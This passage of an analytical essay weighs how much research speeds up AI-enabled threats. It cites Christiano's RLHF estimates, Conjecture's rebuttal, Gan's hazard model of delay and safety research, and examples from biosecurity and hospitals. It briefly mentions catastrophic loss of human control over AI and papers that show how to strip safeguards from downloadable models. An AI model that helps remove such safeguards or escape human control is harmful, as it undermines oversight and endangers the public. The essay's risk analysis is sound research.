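Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano's "wild" guess was that this work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. Christiano thought that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because hardly anyone was working to reduce AI risks then.

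In the comments, a critic argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that this was only 2 to 5 percent of the critic's estimate of total AI investment. He said an increase of that size might bring artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) one or two weeks closer, and that not releasing ChatGPT might have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic replied that the extra money was more directly aimed at general AI and should count three to five times as much.

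Both sides' estimates were guesses. But if releasing ChatGPT moved the date by only a few weeks, an ordinary paper is unlikely to move it by even one week. A paper might still have a larger effect on one narrow threat than on AI as a whole, for example by showing how to remove the safeguards from models that people can already download.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, objected that nobody should count on others to make the same discovery, because few researchers work at the frontier and they miss obvious ideas. It also warned that many small accelerations add up. If 26 projects each bring a threat forward by a week, the total is six months. If each project has an 80 percent chance of being matched by somebody outside the group, the expected total is about five weeks, which is still more than Christiano's highest guess for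 ChatGPT.

Conjecture also argues, less convincingly, that a small early gain has large later effects because progress is exponential. Although the gap in ability does grow, a one-time gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. If ability doubles every year, a 1 percent gain brings each milestone forward by about five days. The time gap grows only if the early gain speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment. If growth were 1 percent faster for five years, a milestone at the end of that period would come about 18 days early.

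Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures the value of delay by what researchers do with the time. The model covers the danger of people permanently losing control of AI, not of someone misusing it. Gan adds up the monthly chances of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard, H, so the total probability is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so H is 1.386. Under one policy, the AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, finishing at most twelve months late. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent and H to 0.083, so each month of delay removes about 0.11 from H on average.

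The benefit comes from the safety research, and Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive such research is. The starting figure of 75 percent is also a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. A month's delay in a hacking tool, by contrast, helps even if defenders do nothing new.

Gan also separates state hazard, the danger during each month that a model of a given ability exists, from step hazard, the danger of creating a stronger one. Slower progress adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Harm from attackers resembles state hazard because it builds up for as long as they have the capability and the defense is missing.

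Other analyses estimate the value of the whole future, and they don't always find that more time is better. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that delaying very advanced AI gives people more time to make it safe but leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, including synthetic biology, that such AI might reduce. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if advanced AI arrives after a medium wait than after a short one, and 55 to 90 percent more than after a long one. A short wait makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, and a long one gives authoritarian governments more influence. These estimates depend on political forecasts that the exposure model doesn't need, but they show that a delay could help one defense and still be bad overall.

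### Reasons the cost may be smaller

A research advance can bring forward defensive tools as well as threats. In the water utility example, AI cut the time to replace pump controllers from 24 months to 18.6. If the same AI arrives six months early, a utility that starts its project during those months finishes 5.4 months sooner, which makes up for 90 percent of the threat's earlier arrival. A utility that has already written its specification and programmed its controllers gains nothing, because it is only waiting for budgets, deliveries and planned stops. Releasing a model's weights also doesn't bring defensive tools forward if defenders were already using the model.

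An early but mild incident might frighten governments into acting. Epstein and colleagues describe American DNA screening as having developed through a series of reactive steps, and Mehta and Hopkins list biosecurity incidents among the reasons it now has political support. If a threat arriving six months earlier had a 50% chance of causing an incident that brought a screening law forward by a year, the expected gain would equal the six months lost. A 50% chance is high, given how slowly the US government acted after the poliovirus experiment.

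Delaying a threat also helps little when the defense against it has stalled. Suppose the chance of an engineered epidemic is 1 percent a year and screening never improves. Over a century, the chance of at least one epidemic is 63.4 percent if the threat arrives on time and 63.2 percent if it arrives six months late. The delay spares people half a year of danger but mostly just postpones the epidemic. Passing the screening law would do far more.

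Holding back AI progress can make a threat arrive more suddenly. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, thinks limited or temporary restraint in AI development can significantly improve safety. But he also warns of an "overhang", in which unused progress accumulates and then hits a society that has not adapted. For example, if chips keep getting cheaper while a developer withholds a hacking model, more criminals can afford to run it on the day it comes out. Harm would then start at a higher rate than it would have six months earlier, and part of the benefit of the delay would be lost.

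### Reasons the cost may be larger

The estimates treat each threat separately, but one general-purpose model can bring several forward at once. The direct costs then add up, and the same defenders have to handle all the threats. Suppose a hospital's security team can handle 10 repairs a week. If 8 come in each week, the queue formula that Cosandal and colleagues use gives an average repair time of half a week, including the wait (1/(10 − 8)). If a second threat adds 1.5 repairs a week, the average rises to two weeks, so a 19 percent increase in workload quadruples the delay. The response share may then be negative, because the early threat slows down work on everything else.

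Some harm also continues after the window closes. If attackers copy a hospital's records during the added six months, patching the flaw afterward won't undo the theft, and patients can't replace their medical histories the way they could a stolen password. An epidemic that starts in the last week before screening takes effect will keep spreading afterward, and vaccines may come too late for many people. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history and still left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Righetti's death estimates include the later course of an epidemic, but the figures for software and equipment cover only the time during which attackers can get in.
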